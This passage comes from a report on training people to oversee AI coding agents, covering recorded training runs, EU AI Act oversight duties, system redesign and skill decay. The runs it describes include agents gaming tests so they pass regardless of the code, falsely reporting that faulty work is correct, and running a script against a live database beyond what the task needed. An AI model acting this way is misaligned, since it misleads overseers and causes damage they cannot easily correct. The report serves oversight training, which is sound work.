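| 2. Correct the dates on invoices (15 minutes) | A test fails three times before the agent finds the repair | Wait |
| 3. Include refunds in customers' totals (20 minutes) | The supplied tests pass, but the program ignores refunds | Test a refund, then reject the work |
| 4. Speed up a monthly report (15 minutes) | The agent prepares to reorganise the live database, and the automated check raises no alarm | Stop it at once |
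| 5. Update the tax rates (5 minutes) | The agent edits a file outside the billing folder, which is where the rates are | Leave it alone |
| 6. Speed up the tests (20 minutes) | The agent makes the tests reuse old results, so they pass whatever the program does | Stop it and look at the tests |

In the second run, one trainee stops the agent after the third failed test. The instructor has already restarted 20 copies of the agent from that point, and 19 of them finished the job. Leaving the agent alone would lose about five minutes on average (a 1 in 20 chance of losing 100 minutes), while stopping it loses ten. If two copies had failed, the average loss would have been the same for both choices. Twenty copies give only a rough estimate, so the instructor should present the stop as a close decision rather than a blunder.

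The third run uses the refund fault from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. It suits an early session because it was the easiest of their six silent faults. Participants fixed it 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the hardest. The recording pauses when the agent reports that it has finished, and the trainees write down which requirement the tests have not covered. One trainee enters a charge of £50 and a refund of £50, predicts a total of zero, but gets £50.

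Another trainee asks the agent to check its own work, and it replies that everything is correct. Some participants in the experiment also left the checking to the agent. As a hint, the instructor asks this trainee which kinds of payment the program has to treat differently. A fault that someone finds only after a hint should not count as one they would have caught at work.

The fourth run never freezes. At step 22 the agent opens a settings file that contains the live database's address. At step 24 it writes a script that would reorganise the database at that address, and at step 27 it runs the script. Step 24 is the first point at which the evidence clearly justifies stopping the agent. One trainee stops it at step 26, two steps late but just before the damage, while another is still waiting for a warning, and none comes.

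The last run contains a fault that the trainees haven't been taught about. They have seen agents disable tests, but here every test still runs and passes. The main cue is that the tests now finish in two seconds instead of three minutes. A successful repair might also make them faster, so the trainees have to break the program on purpose and see whether a test fails.

The debriefing takes the remaining half hour. Before hearing the outcomes, each trainee writes down when they first became suspicious, why, and how carefully they checked. This prevents them from remembering a suspicion they never had. The instructor then plays the end of each run and reviews the timing of the stops.

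For every failure a trainee missed, the group also asks whether the trainee didn't look, misread the evidence, or had no way of seeing it. If the live database's address looks almost the same as the copy's, the employer should change how the screen displays it. Six runs are far too few to grade anyone, but enough to choose what each person should practise next.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, covers staff oversight in *Article 26*, which appears in the European Commission's online guide to the Act. Organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. They must also suspend a system's use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. The article does not specify the training's length or content,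 or how to test it.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on the design of these systems, more specifically requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and halt it "in a safe state". The last requirement matters when an agent is halfway through changing a database, because an abrupt stop could leave the data inconsistent.

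Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. An hour of slides might meet that requirement, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues, knowing about an agent's risks did not seem to make developers more careful.

The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Having a partner did not reduce errors in Skitka's flying experiment, but those partners worked together, so separate checks might do better.

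These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026 and set these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that select job applicants.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.
- 2 August 2030 at the latest for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones.

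Other systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. An agent that repairs a shop's billing program would probably not count as high-risk.

Organisations that provide or use AI systems of any kind already have a weaker duty, which is to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Under wording in force since July 2026, they explicitly do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer could therefore comply without checking whether any of its supervisors can recognise a failing run.

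### Should employers redesign the system instead?

If the agent in the fourth run had lacked access to the live database, nobody would have had to stop it. Removing that access might take an engineer an hour and would protect every supervisor on every shift. Training takes hours from each person, and some will still miss the problem. Anthropic's experiment supports a technical fix for permission prompts too, since the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

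Herrmann goes further and argues that if people routinely have to intervene, the employer should replace or reconfigure the system. Gaube and colleagues add that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting agents in real time, so such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them.

This argument seems right for failures that designers can foresee and block, and an employer should fix those before paying for a course. It is weaker for failures that depend on what the user wanted. No access rule would have stopped the agent from ignoring refunds, because every action it took was allowed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also found incidents that an approval checkpoint or a lower level of autonomy would have missed, so adding more approval prompts would be a weak redesign.

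Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools help, and many of their own proposals are software changes, such as grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. But they note that people rarely read explanations in detail, and that the explanations can be wrong or steer people towards the AI's answer. Better screens also don't help someone who is tired after hours of approvals or who does not understand the work.

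Their paper is a position paper and tests none of this. A trial could give one group a better interface, one a course, one both and one neither. It would show whether training still helps once the interface is good, which matters most to an employer that has already fixed the obvious problems with its interface.

### Do the skills expire with each new model?

Some of what supervisors learn will go out of date. For example, seeing an agent edit unrelated files may once have tripled the odds that its run was failing. If a new model makes such edits just as often in sound runs as in failing ones, they no longer help predict failure, and a supervisor who still relies on them will stop sound runs.

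Knowledge of the work itself should last longer than knowledge of a particular model, and it may matter more. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that someone who understands billing and can write a good test will remain useful when the model changes.

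Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also erodes the skills it depends on, because people stop doing the work themselves. They recommend that supervisors regularly do their tasks without AI. For programmers, that might mean writing and testing a small feature by hand every few weeks, though the right amount is unknown.

When a new model arrives, the instructor can give it the same tasks as the old one and count again how often each cue appears in its failing and sound runs. Supervisors then take a short test on the new recordings, and the instructor drops any cues that no longer work. An employer might keep using the old model for high-stakes work until this is done. Supervisors should also take a test some weeks after the course, even if the model has not changed, because a test on the last day cannot show what they will remember.

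Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' output at work between tests, and using misses to trigger a break, a change of duties or more training. The errors must be harmless, as they were in Anthropic's experiment. Someone who catches 80% of planted errors has an 89% chance of missing at least one out of ten, so an employer who retrained people after every miss would soon be retraining almost everybody.

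Mitchell and colleagues also warn that testing supervisors with planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge performance. Supervisors who expect to be judged this way may concentrate on spotting the planted errors, which may not resemble the agent's own.
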